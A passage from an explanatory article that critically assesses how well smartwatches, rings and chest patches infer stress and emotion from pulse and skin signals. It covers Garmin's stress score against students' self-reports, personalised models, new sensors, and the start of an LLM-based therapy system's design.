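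The ten-second window is also too short for a reliable estimate of HRV, since it contains only about 12 heartbeats at 70 beats a minute. The watch took 25 readings a second, or one every 40 milliseconds, which is about the size of the beat-to-beat differences that RMSSD measures. The emotion labels may be poorly timed. People were recalling a moment some minutes earlier, and if the emotion peaked a minute before or after that moment, the window would miss the peak. The movement labels came from a sensor that recorded at the same time as the pulse, so their more precise timing may explain some of the gap between activity and emotion detection.

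The researchers used pulse as the only physiological signal, without skin conductance, which rose more consistently across emotions in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues. Movement sensor data could have helped a model discount a fast pulse caused by climbing stairs, but the researchers used it only to label activity.

Kunc and colleagues tested one pretraining method on one emotion dataset, from healthy people of a single nationality. They excluded anyone with cardiovascular disease or a mental health disorder. They also excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more, because their optical signal was worse. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about people with depression or anxiety, who might find such monitoring most useful. Kunc and colleagues advise people with heart or mental health conditions not to use emotion recognition systems trained on healthy people.

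### Do larger or more personal models do better?

A foundation model is a large network that researchers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks. In *Pulse-PPG*, Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 40,000 hours of daily-life pulse recordings from 84 people, more than six times the data used to train the Wrocław encoder. They used four-minute windows because earlier studies had found that bodily responses to stress rise and fall over about that time. They also kept the noise in the recordings because distortion from movement can indicate what the wearer is doing.

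After fine-tuning, the model separated stress from non-stress in WESAD with an F1 score of 0.94. The published accuracy is consistent with a test on only 73 one-minute windows, about two people's data. The F1 score was 0.59 on daily-life stress reports from people left out of training. Saha and colleagues compare this with 0.39 for always giving the same answer, but random guessing would score about 0.49. The model's accuracy was 62.5 per cent, slightly lower than the 62.9 per cent from always giving the most common answer. Its AUROC was also 0.59, so given one stressed minute and one unstressed minute, it would identify the stressed one 59 per cent of the time.

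This result is weak, but better than the Wrocław encoder's result with new people. More data or longer windows may have helped, so the Wrocław result does not rule out general pulse models. The comparison is loose because Saha and colleagues asked about stress and counted "unsure" as stressed. Their study also used a detector in the watch to choose when to ask, so its negative cases may have been unusually difficult too.

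Personal models have produced much higher scores elsewhere. In *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data*, Kargarandehkordi, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) followed 20 adults with high blood pressure for about 24 days. Participants wore a Fitbit, measured their blood pressure at the wrist and rated their stress an average of 185 times. Sixteen had enough high-stress reports to analyse. Personal models averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for one model trained on everybody, and scored higher for 13 of the 16 participants.

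That advantage is probably overstated. Kargarandehkordi and colleagues chose the best of several models for each person using the same data they scored it on, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the benefit. One participant's perfect score came from test data in which only 0.52 per cent of reports were high-stress, which probably means a single report. The models also used blood pressure and the time of day, so they could have learned which parts of someone's working day were stressful without detecting stress in the body.

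An earlier smartwatch study also scored higher than the Wrocław personal models. Grzeszczyk, Lisowska and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Emotional Valence from Wearables*, reached an F1 score of 0.65 when separating high from low positive affect in 15 people. They left out the neutral reports, which are the hardest to classify, and tested the model on later reports from people already in the training data. Only 216 of the 482 reports had usable heart features.

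### Starting without any labels

Personal models need labels from each new user, which is called the cold-start problem. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, tried to avoid it by using the person's unlabelled recordings. For each new window, their system finds the 16 most similar windows from the same person and uses them to adjust the classifier's internal summary of the new window. It measures similarity with existing foundation models, including one trained on speech.

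On the three WESAD conditions, this raised the F1 score for new people from 0.77 to 0.82. The score was still 0.81 when the system could use only the new person's earlier recordings, supplemented by other people's. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.69, lower than with no adjustment, when the system used only other people's recordings. A person's own earlier, unlabelled recordings may therefore help, at least in a laboratory session.

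Fine-tuning on about 40 labelled windows from the new person helped much more, raising the score to 0.95. But Simon and Chetouani used 60-second windows that started every three seconds, so the test data could again contain near-copies of the training windows. If they chose the 40 at random, almost nine in ten of the remaining windows would overlap with at least one of them. The labels also came from the same stress test that the model then had to recognise, so a watch owner would have to go through something similar to supply them.

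Personalising a model in daily life requires the wearer to answer the questionnaires that passive sensing was meant to replace. The Wrocław participants could earn up to 150 US dollars, with bonuses for answering at least 40 or 60 per cent of the app's emotion prompts. Kunc and colleagues still expected answers to become rarer over the four weeks, and reserved the whole second half for testing partly for that reason. A wearer might also have to keep answering, because the way people rate their feelings changes over time. Kunc and colleagues give the example of someone who rates finding five dollars as completely positive, and later gives winning the lottery the same rating. As a compromise, they suggest grouping people with similar traits, so that a new user could start with a model trained on others in their group.

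The extra answers may not make the sensors useful either. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, studied 242 outpatients with conditions such as depression and anxiety disorders. The patients rated their negative feelings from 1 to 7, up to eight times a day for two weeks. The models predicted these ratings from heart rate, steps and activity recorded by a smartwatch, location from a phone, and details such as the weather. For people already in the training data, the best personalised model was off by an average of 0.596 points, compared with 0.600 for predicting each person's own average every time. Models without personal information were off by more than 0.9.

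Personalisation thus helped mainly because people differ in how bad they usually feel. A person's average cannot show when they feel worse than usual, which a system offering timely help would need to detect. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* reports a similar result for phone data without physiological signals, where models that were not personalised did significantly worse than each person's average.

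Hammelrath and colleagues also tested their models on 24 new people. Without any ratings from these people, the models explained almost none of the variation in how they felt. The researchers then adapted a neural network to each person using the first 80 per cent of that person's data, or about 68 ratings for a typical patient. The network's average error on the remaining ratings was 0.693 points, slightly worse than the 0.682 points from simply predicting the average of the person's earlier ratings.

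## A consumer stress score compared with students' own reports

The smartwatch models in the Wrocław experiment were research prototypes, but Garmin watches already show their wearers a stress score from 0 to 100. In the manual page *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, Garmin calls scores up to 25 a resting state, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium stress and anything higher high stress. It says the score can help "identify stressful moments throughout your day". Researchers compared the score with three months of self-reports from 730 students in the Netherlands and found almost no connection.

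### From heartbeats to a score

The score comes from software by the Finnish company Firstbeat. The formula is secret, but Firstbeat's *Stress and Recovery Analysis Method Based on 24-hour Heart Rate Variability* (2014) outlines the method. That method uses day-long recordings from a heart rate monitor, so the version in a watch may differ.

The software first uses the wearer's age, gender, height, weight and usual activity level to estimate limits such as maximum heart rate. It corrects false and missed heartbeats and calculates several measures of HRV, including RMSSD. A neural network then estimates breathing rate and oxygen use from the heartbeats alone. Finally, the software divides the recording into stretches in which the body's state is steady, and sorts each one by asking these questions in order:

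1. Is estimated oxygen use above 20 per cent of the person's maximum? If so, the stretch is physical activity.
2. Is the body still recovering from exertion? If so, it is recovery from exercise.
3. Is heart rate low for this person, and HRV high and even? If so, it is relaxation.
4. Is heart rate raised, HRV below the person's resting level, and breathing slow relative to heart rate? If so, it is stress.

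Anything left over is labelled "unrecognised". The watch produces a score every three minutes but leaves a gap when it detects exercise. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* cautions that posture and time of day may still affect the remaining scores.

Leaving out exercise deals with one problem from the Wrocław experiment. The watch should show no score when the woman from the café climbs the stairs to her flat. But it cannot discount her conversation, because she is sitting still while her heart speeds up with pleasure. Firstbeat acknowledges that the body responds similarly to positive and negative stress. Its list of "stress factors" that may affect the results includes excitement, coffee, digestion, saunas and pregnancy.

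Firstbeat defines stress as a state in which sympathetic activity dominates parasympathetic activity. Carter and colleagues say HRV cannot specifically measure this balance. By Firstbeat's definition, people in the company's database of about 51,000 days of recordings spent an average of 51 per cent of the day in stress. The average was 52 per cent on workdays and 49 per cent on days off, a surprisingly small difference if the method measures what most people mean by stress.

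### Four questionnaires a day for 85 days

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, used data from WARN-D, a project to build an early warning system for depression in students. The project recruited about 2,000 students in four groups. The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day, they received a prompt in a phone app to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The researchers matched each answer with the average Garmin stress score over the surrounding 30 minutes.

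The researchers set aside some students' data for future prediction studies. This left 1,193 students with an average age of 22.5, four fifths of them women. Of these, 730 had enough data for the stress analysis. The figure of nearly 800 in many press reports comes from the tiredness analysis, which included 781 students.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average relationship while allowing each person to differ from it. It separates two questions that a simple correlation would mix up. One is whether a student's score rises when she feels more stressed than she usually does. The other is whether students who generally feel more stressed have higher scores than other students. In simplified form, the model is:

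score = b₀ + (b₁ + u₁) × (answer − student's average answer) + b₂ × student's average answer + time of day + u₀ + remainder

Here b₁ is the average change in the score for each step on the seven-point scale, and u₁ is how much a student's change differs from that average. b₂ compares students with each other, b₀ is a common starting level, and u₀ allows each student's scores to be higher or lower overall.

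### Three points out of a hundred

Siepe and colleagues estimated b₁ at 0.49 points per step, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.63. The lowest and highest answers are six steps apart, so the score rises by only about 3 points between them, compared with a standard deviation of about 22 in a typical student's scores.

The standardised effect expresses the same result in standard deviations. A typical student's answers had a standard deviation of 1.18, so:

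standardised effect ≈ 0.49 × 1.18 / 21.66 ≈ 0.027

The published value, calculated from each person's own data, is 0.026. Suppose the watch scored a student twice at the same time of day, once when she answered 1 and once when she answered 7. If her scores follow a bell curve, the second score would be higher about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link is statistically reliable because the study was so large, but it is too weak for a wearer to learn anything about a particular moment from the score.

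The score depended much more on the time of day than on how stressed students said they felt. It was about 23 points higher around the evening questionnaire than around the morning one, nearly eight times the difference in score between the lowest and highest levels of reported stress. Even without adjusting for time of day, students' answers explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores.

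Students who felt more stressed in general did not reliably have higher scores either. The estimate for b₂ was 0.56, but its confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 1.14.

The 30-minute window could have caused the weak result, so Siepe and colleagues also tried windows of 15, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. They placed each window before, around or after the answer, which made 15 combinations. The average change per step ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points, so even the best window gave a difference of only 4 points across the whole scale. Using roughly the highest score in each window instead of the average helped only slightly. The link was weaker in the two groups that took part in summer, and absent in one of them. The researchers could not explain why.

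The watch's readings agreed better with students' answers about tiredness and sleep. The researchers compared reported tiredness with Garmin's Body Battery, which is supposed to measure the body's energy reserves. They compared how well students said they had slept with the hours of sleep the watch recorded.

| Statement rated from 1 to 7 | Watch measure | Change per step | Lowest to highest answer | Typical spread within a person | Standardised effect |
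|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score | +0.49 points | +2.9 points | 21.7 points | 0.026 |
| "I feel tired right now" | Body Battery | −1.55 points | −9.3 points | 25.0 points | −0.082 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Sleep duration | +20 minutes | +2 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.26 |

The result for sleep is ten times as strong as the one for stress, although sleep duration and sleep quality are different things. Some of the agreement on sleep may also have arisen because students checked their watch's sleep data before answering. A reader of the fitness technology site the5krunner commented that people asked how they slept tend to repeat what their watch showed.

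A watch can agree with students' own reports of sleep and still be a poor measure of mood. Lutz and Veltmann (2025), in *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood*, studied 53 adolescents with Apple Watches. The adolescents' mood was better on days when they said they had slept well, but it was not linked to the sleep duration their watches recorded.

### Did the watch match anyone's feelings?

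The relationship between the stress score and students' own reports varied considerably from student to student. The standard deviation of the students' slopes was 1.29 points. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 95 per cent of them lie between −2.0 and +3.0 points per step. The study therefore does not support the claim in some press accounts that no participant's readings matched how they felt.

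For a student at the upper end of that range, the score would rise by about 18 points between the lowest and highest answers. This rise is noticeable but smaller than the typical spread of 22 points, so many individual readings would be misleading. For a student at the lower end, the score would fall by about 12 points as the student felt more stressed. About 35 per cent of students would have a negative slope.

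According to Leiden University's summary of press coverage, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* reported that the watch gave the opposite result in a quarter of cases. This may refer to students with a negative slope, but many of those slopes would be close to zero. A slope near zero means that the score was unrelated to the student's felt stress, not that it was wrong a quarter of the time.

Leiden University's own announcement, *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, was also misleading. It reported that students rarely said they felt stressed when their watch indicated stress. But their average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, so they rarely reported feeling very stressed at any time. Even a fairly good stress score would often have been high when the wearer felt calm.

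### Why the score and the answers disagree

The explanation best supported by other evidence is that felt stress and bodily activation differ. Siepe and colleagues point to earlier work that linked sensor-based stress measures to both positive and negative feelings. The body can also be activated without the person noticing. In one study they cite, the same watch recorded higher heart rates and stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

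A faulty sensor could produce the same disagreement. In *Garmin Vivosmart can’t measure stress* (2025), the5krunner objects that nobody outside the company had checked the HRV readings of this 2018 watch. A laboratory experiment partly answers this objection. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues compared the Vivosmart 4 with a chest strap in 60 people who alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks. The Garmin score differed between stress and rest, and it correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the chest strap. The score therefore reflects heart activity, at least when people sit in a laboratory.

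Heart rate was better than the Garmin score at predicting how stressed people said they were. The extra processing Firstbeat uses to produce the score may remove useful information, or heart rate may have been a good sign of effort in those tasks.

Siepe and colleagues also found an abrupt break in the distribution of the watch's scores at 25, the top of the resting band. About 57 per cent of all scores were at or below 25. The researchers speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Sleep probably accounts for many of the low scores, but it would not explain a sudden break at a category boundary.

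The students' answers have weaknesses too. Each stress rating came from one statement. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review of smartphone questionnaires, found that relatively few studies had good evidence that their questions were valid or reliable. Because the researchers do not say how they explained "stressed" to participants, the5krunner considers the statement too vague. But Garmin sells the score to people who use the word in its everyday sense, so it is reasonable to test the score against that sense.

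Random error in the answers and scores would weaken any link between them, but probably not by enough to explain this result. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of scores)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. Even if it were only 0.25 for both measures, which would be very poor, the observed effect of 0.026 would imply a true effect of about 0.10, which is still weak. The sleep question was also a single statement, and its answers varied within each person about as much as the stress answers did, but it produced a much stronger result.

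Missing data is harder to rule out. The typical student in the analysis had no answer for 33 per cent of the questionnaires and no stress score for 42 per cent. The researchers also left out 463 of the 1,193 students, most often because they had both too few answers and too little watch data. The gaps were not random, since the watch gives no score during exercise. A student cycling to an exam in a panic, for example, would get no stress score. Students may also have skipped questionnaires when they were under the most pressure.

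The study provides little evidence about people with serious mental health problems, because WARN-D excluded students who had moderate or severe depression, were in treatment for certain mental health problems, or had moderate to severe suicidal thoughts. Among participants, depressive symptoms made no clear difference to how well the score matched their answers. Most of the comparisons were between calm and slightly stressed moments, so a score that responded only to intense stress could have looked worse than it is. The model also assumed that each step on the scale changes the score by the same amount.

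### Other studies of the score

A smaller Dutch study supports the idea that the score measures activation. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues asked 95 healthy university students about their mood five times a day for 28 days. The Garmin score was linked to positive moods of high or moderate intensity, but not to negative moods. It was lower when students felt calmer or more relaxed. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading to consumers.

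If the score measures activation, it should also rise with intense negative moods. The study found no such link, possibly because healthy students reported too few of those moods for it to detect one. The result is therefore good evidence that a high score can accompany a pleasant feeling, but weaker evidence that the score is unrelated to unpleasant ones.

Some studies have linked these scores to stress. In *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, Jun, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people the same model of watch for two weeks. Scores over the previous hour tended to be higher when participants reported discrimination, another stressful event or current stress, although the links varied in size and statistical significance. The strongest link was with microaggressions, such as hearing someone use the wrong pronoun.

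Jun and colleagues asked about specific events as well as feelings, and chose people who had recently experienced stress related to being LGBTQ+. Both choices could have made a link easier to find. But most of their stress measures covered only 14 people, so the result is tentative. They also cite a two-week study in which an HRV-based score for the previous hour predicted how stressed people felt. Siepe and colleagues included the hour before each answer among the 15 windows they tried, so the length of the window cannot explain why they found so little.

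Firstbeat selected the studies it cites in support of its own method. In one, people who were more content at work had less measured stress, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.51 on two workdays. Each correlation is across different people on a single day, so it does not show that a person's score rises when that person feels worse.

The Dutch study of 730 students deserves more weight than these results because it followed many more people for much longer. Large samples are rare in this field. Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and found that about half used the 15-person WESAD dataset. However, Siepe and colleagues did not register their analysis of the Dutch data in advance, and they tested only one watch, though the5krunner suspects that Garmin's newer sensors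 and software would have made little difference.

### What Garmin says about the score

Garmin describes stress tracking as a source of insight into "the body’s fight-or-flight response to stressors". The company also acknowledges on its website that public speaking and running upstairs can both make the heart race, for very different reasons, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress*. Gizmodo asked Garmin to comment on the Dutch findings, but the article includes no reply.

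Garmin recommends wearing the watch as much as possible, especially during sleep, so that the software can learn the wearer's full range of stress and relaxation. This could help the software detect whether a heart rate is high for that person, but not whether the person is enjoying herself.

In support of its watches, Garmin cites the laboratory study by Amin and colleagues, in which 35 people wore a different model, the Forerunner 55. Varun Mishra, one of the researchers, called that watch a good alternative to electrocardiogram-based research devices. The study is evidence for the quality of the sensor data, which other software could use to detect stress, but it does not show that the 0 to 100 score matches how people feel in daily life.

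Others have defended the score by arguing that exercise is a form of stress too, but Garmin's all-day score leaves workouts out, so this defence does not apply to it. The fitness site Pulse, quoted by the5krunner, wrote that a device which identifies a workout as highly stressful "is working perfectly".

Van der Mee, interviewed in VU Amsterdam's *Smartwatches' Stress Monitors Fail to Distinguish Between Excitement and Stress* (2023), warned that many people believe a high stress reading on their watch and may start to worry or feel worse. She wants legislators to act on makers' claims and wants a more neutral word to replace "stress".

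Researchers can also take the score's name literally. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* measured doctors' stress by counting the minutes in which their Garmin score was above 50. Given the Dutch results, those minutes are better read as periods of bodily activation, since a doctor absorbed in an interesting case could have as many of them as a doctor overwhelmed by messages.

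Siepe and colleagues do not conclude that the score is useless. It may contain information that people's own reports miss, and could still help predict later changes in health. Researchers would have to test this by checking whether adding the score to people's answers improves those predictions.

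## New sensors in 2026: a ring and a wearable polygraph

The Garmin score relies on heart signals, so measuring other body signals as well might improve on it. Two groups presented devices in 2026 that also measure sweat gland activity. One is a smart ring from the University of Southern California. McRae (2026) credited it with 92 per cent accuracy in *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you*. The other is a chest patch that Northwestern University announced in May as a wearable polygraph, or lie detector.

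The evidence that the ring and the wearable polygraph measure the body more accurately is better than the evidence that they help a model infer feelings more accurately. Researchers check the measurements against another instrument, but they have to check the inferences against what people feel.

### Measuring sweat with light

Skin conductance sensors need electrodes that touch the skin. The dry electrodes in a watch lose contact when the watch moves, and the gel on laboratory electrodes can dry out and make the signal drift. The ring uses light instead of electrodes. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Detecting Human Stress with Light* (2026), it shines two wavelengths of near-infrared light into the finger. Light at 960 nanometres (nm) responds to the water that sweat brings into the skin, and light at 1,250 nm serves as a reference.

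To see why a reference helps, suppose 100 units of light return at each wavelength. The sweat glands then fill, and the light at 960 nm drops to 98 while the reference stays at 100, so the ratio is 0.98. If the ring then slips and both signals lose a tenth, they fall to 88.2 and 90, but the ratio is still 0.98. Real tissue affects the two wavelengths differently, so the effect of a slip would not cancel out this neatly.

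The same optics pick up the pulse, from which the ring computes heart rate and HRV. A small neural network (27.65 kilobytes) runs on the ring itself. Running it there extended battery life from about 4.2 hours to 6 and cut the wait for a result from roughly 10 seconds to 33 milliseconds. It also lets the raw recordings stay on the ring, although a stress reading is personal information too.

The results come from very few people. In four of them, the timing of the optical signal matched that of a commercial gel sensor by 86 per cent on average, as Вильтовский reports in *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, an article on the Russian site Lifehacker. That comparison concerns sweat-gland activity. The article also gives figures for detecting stress:

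| Test | People | Ring | Gel sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress or relaxation, short sessions | 6 | 92.3% | 77.95% |
| With exercise and heat added | At most 6 | 100% | 74.58% |
| After 12 hours of wear | 2 | 79.55% | 57.35% |

If the ring failed completely for one wearer in five, a random group of six would include none of those wearers about a quarter of the time, and a group of two would include none 64 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depends on whether the network had trained on the same people and on how much of the recording counted as stress, but neither article gives these details. The labels presumably came from the tasks people did, as in WESAD, rather than from their own reports.

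The perfect score is odd because exercise and heat should have made the test harder. Adding easy examples of exercise would raise the average but leave the earlier mistakes in place, so the researchers must have used different recordings or a differently trained network for that test.

The ring's lead over the gel sensor may not come from the optical method either. If the gel sensor supplied only skin conductance, the ring's network had an advantage because it could also use pulse, movement and temperature. The 12-hour result is better evidence for the optical method, because the gel sensor's accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common states. But the ring was also less accurate than in the short sessions, and its battery lasts only half as long as the test.

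An accelerometer and a temperature sensor help the ring separate stress from exercise and heat. A fast pulse and active sweat glands during vigorous movement suggest exercise, and the same signs with warm skin suggest heat. Without vigorous movement or warm skin, stress is more likely. Like Garmin's exclusion of exercise, this method cannot distinguish stress from happy excitement in someone who is sitting still, and it could miss stress during exercise.

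The team plans a year-long study of 40 people in office conditions, with a wider range of mental and social stressors. Yasser Khan, who led the work with the doctoral student Md Farhad Hassan, also wants to find out how heavy sweat on the skin's surface affects the light. Until then, it remains uncertain how well the ring works in heat.

### A polygraph on the chest

Northwestern's patch began with a request from paediatricians in Chicago who wanted to monitor stress in babies during hospital stays. Nurses now judge babies' stress partly from crying, facial expressions and movement. "We wanted to take subjectivity out of these assessments," the engineer John Rogers says in Northwestern University's *Wearable Polygraph Detects Hidden Stress* (2026).

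The patch weighs less than 8 grams. A motion sensor and a microphone pick up the vibrations and sounds of the heart and lungs. Other sensors measure skin temperature, skin conductance and the heat flow that accompanies blood circulation near the surface. Software on a phone, watch or tablet looks for patterns of stress.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Researchers study wireless lie detector to diagnose sleep problems in children* lists seven features that the software uses: heart rate, HRV, the loudness of the heart sounds, breathing rate, variation in breathing rate, electrodermal activity and skin temperature. The software analyses them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the kind that mislabelled the invented Chloe in the first section. Carlos Egea Santaolalla, a sleep specialist, warns in the same article that the classifier performs poorly on patients who differ from the small original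 group. It also ignores earlier readings, so it cannot distinguish a heart that is speeding up from one that is slowing down after a climb.

The researchers compared the patch with several established instruments, using a method called Bland-Altman analysis. It takes the difference between two instruments at each reading and calculates the range that should contain about 95 per cent of the differences:

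limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the patch reads 1 beat per minute higher than an electrocardiogram on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the limits of agreement are −2.9 and +4.9 beats per minute. Limits this narrow would make the patch a good heart rate monitor, but they wouldn't show that it can distinguish between fear, excitement and pain.

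The patch's strongest results come from monitoring sleep. In 13 children, its sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of other periods it correctly left unflagged) for detecting awakenings were both 98.6 per cent. It did about as well for shallow breathing and drops in blood oxygen. The sample was small, but the labels were good because a hospital sleep test can record when a child wakes or stops breathing properly.

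Stress has no such reference. The patch's measurements closely matched those of a commercial polygraph while people answered sensitive questions in a mock lie-detector test. They also rose with pupil size as people tried to understand speech in increasing noise. But a polygraph, like the patch, measures bodily activation, and pupils widen with mental effort, so neither comparison shows that people felt distressed.

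The newsletter Cut to Hecuba gives the classifier's best results:

| Type of stress | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 97% | 99% |
| Polygraph questions | 94% | 90% |
| Mental effort and social anxiety | 87% | 86% |

The scores are lowest for the kind of stress that matters most for mental well-being. At a specificity of 86 per cent, 14 in 100 unstressed readings trigger a false alarm, and these would accumulate over a day of wear.

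"Stress" also covers very different experiences here. In one experiment, people put their hands in ice-cold water, which hurts. Northwestern University says adding a brain-activity sensor could bring the researchers closer to distinguishing stress from pain. That distinction could determine whether a nurse gives a baby in hospital pain relief or simply holds the child. The researchers tested stress detection in adults and used the patch on children to study sleep, so the results do not yet show that it can detect stress in babies. Testing it on babies would bring back the subjectivity Rogers wants to remove, because someone else would have to decide when a baby was stressed.

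The patch has not been shown to distinguish exercise from stress. Its motion sensor captures heartbeats and breathing, but none of the seven features measures how much the wearer is moving. Northwestern describes no test in which people exercised.

The researchers also tried the patch in emergency room training, where participants with stronger stress responses tended to perform worse. Northwestern suggests that stress may impair decisions under pressure, but trainees may also have become stressed because they saw the exercise going badly.

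### What better hardware can fix

Sweat measurement has plenty of room for improvement. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, placed two sensors about a centimetre apart on the same wrist. One was the EmbracePlus, the dry-electrode successor to the Empatica E4, and the other was the Shimmer3, a research device with gel electrodes. The average correlation between their signals was only 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Their counts of skin conductance responses per minute were acceptably close in just 5 per cent of comparisons.

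The researchers cleaned each wrist with alcohol and had participants sit still for 15 minutes so that the electrodes could settle. Even in these favourable conditions, they had to exclude 12 of the 53 people because of poor signals. In seven of those cases, the fault lay with the gel device, which was the reference instrument.

The Shimmer3 and the EmbracePlus both showed increases on all four measures of skin conductance during a frightening virtual-reality task. During a timed colour-naming test, the Shimmer3 again showed increases on all four, but the EmbracePlus did on only two. A weak sensor can therefore detect strong reactions but miss mild ones, which are probably more common in daily life. The poor agreement between devices is also a problem for existing models. Researchers recorded WESAD and most of the FEEL datasets with the E4, which Empatica discontinued in 2025, so models trained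 on those datasets may need new data to work on the E4's replacement.

*Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich, 2026) found a similar pattern when 20 young adults wore three devices at once. All three captured large changes, such as between rest and jogging, but were less sensitive to small differences in mental effort. Skin conductance distinguished the tasks most consistently during movement, but participants jogged on the spot with their hands on the back of a chair, which kept their arms fairly still. The paper also cites an experiment by Milstein and Gordon in which the E4's skin conductance readings were unreliable during conversations that involved hand movements. Gesturing while talking can therefore make the data unreliable before anyone tries to infer emotion from it.

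Rings avoid some of these problems but have their own. Khan argues that a ring keeps the optics "snug against the finger all the time". *Development of a Rotation-Robust PPG Sensor for a Smart Ring* reports that rings turn on the finger during long use, which can considerably change the quality of the pulse signal. The sensor it describes was designed to tolerate this, and about 97 per cent of its heart rate readings were within 3 beats a minute of the reference. Engineers are making progress on poor contact, drifting gel and rotation. Movement and temperature sensors can also reduce how often a device mistakes exercise or heat for stress.

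Different feelings can activate the body in the same way, and better hardware can't fix that. Peeters and colleagues used a commercial virtual-reality game in which players walk along a plank 80 storeys above a city and can choose to jump. One player may be terrified and another delighted, while both have racing hearts and sweaty palms. Even with perfect measurements, a model that relied on activation would classify both as stressed.

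Additional kinds of signal might help. Optica, a scientific society, describes a 2026 system that distinguished fear, happiness and relaxation with about 93 per cent accuracy. It used an optical fibre on the chest to measure heartbeat and breathing, and a thermal camera to measure facial temperature. If the three states were equally common, a model that detected only activation would average at most 67 per cent, because it could identify relaxation but would have to guess between fear and happiness. The system must therefore have used something besides activation, perhaps facial temperature or a difference between the situations that produced each emotion. Only a test on new people, with new sources of fear and happiness, could show whether it recognises the emotions themselves. A thermal camera pointed at the face is also much less practical for daily use than a ring.

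### Who the sensors measure less well

Skin colour can affect optical sensors because melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light, as Asif, AlSaafeen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review of 23 studies. Less light returns to the sensor, which makes the pulse harder to detect. It is still unclear whether this makes watches noticeably less accurate. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) describe earlier results as mixed and note that none of those studies had measured the melanin in people's skin. They therefore estimated it in 28 adults with a colour-measuring instrument. Near-infrared light, which the new ring uses, should be less affected by melanin, but six people are too few to test this.

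Body weight may matter too, which is why Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a high body mass index. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) examined weight and skin tone together, comparing four brands of watch against a chest strap while 58 people cycled. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) also used a chest strap and an exercise bike. Such studies can show whether a watch counts heartbeats less accurately for some people, but they do not measure how well it infers emotion.

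An error in heart rate doesn't always cause an error in the inferred emotion. If a watch always reads 5 beats per minute too high for one person, her resting rate of 70 appears as 75 and her stressed rate of 80 as 85, so a model that uses only changes in heart rate still measures a rise of 10. Missed beats are a bigger problem because they distort HRV far more than they distort average heart rate. A watch could therefore pass a heart rate test for people with darker skin and still give them worse stress scores.

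The inference can also fail when the heart rate is measured correctly. Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and some heart conditions, weaken the effect of sympathetic nerves on the heart. Suppose a man who takes one has a panic attack, and his heart rate rises from 60 to 68 instead of to 90. His watch measures 68 correctly, but a model trained on people who do not take the drug may classify him as calm. Heart rhythm disorders that raise HRV could similarly cause a model to classify a stressed person as relaxed.

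Recent validation studies provide little evidence about these groups. Peeters and colleagues excluded people who took medication that could affect their stress response, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular, neurological or mental disorders from their main experiment.

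## Acting on the reading: support that starts before the user asks

A wearer can ignore a wrong stress score, but software that acts on the score may interrupt her for nothing or stay silent when she needs help. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa system, as detecting distress and offering support before the user asks. The doctoral thesis behind it, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), includes plans for unprompted support, but the prototype that volunteers tried only answered typed messages and used invented emotion records.

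### From a pulse to a message

The full design has three emotion models, one each for bodily signals, speech and text. The system can use them separately or combine their answers, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. In its "proactive" mode it would step in when it detects a negative state, for instance with a short spoken breathing exercise for a driver or a guided meditation for someone at home. The prototype has only the first model, and only for the pulse. It is meant to work like this:

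1. A smartwatch records the pulse. Software keeps rhythms of roughly 40 to 220 beats a minute and cuts the signal into one-minute windows.
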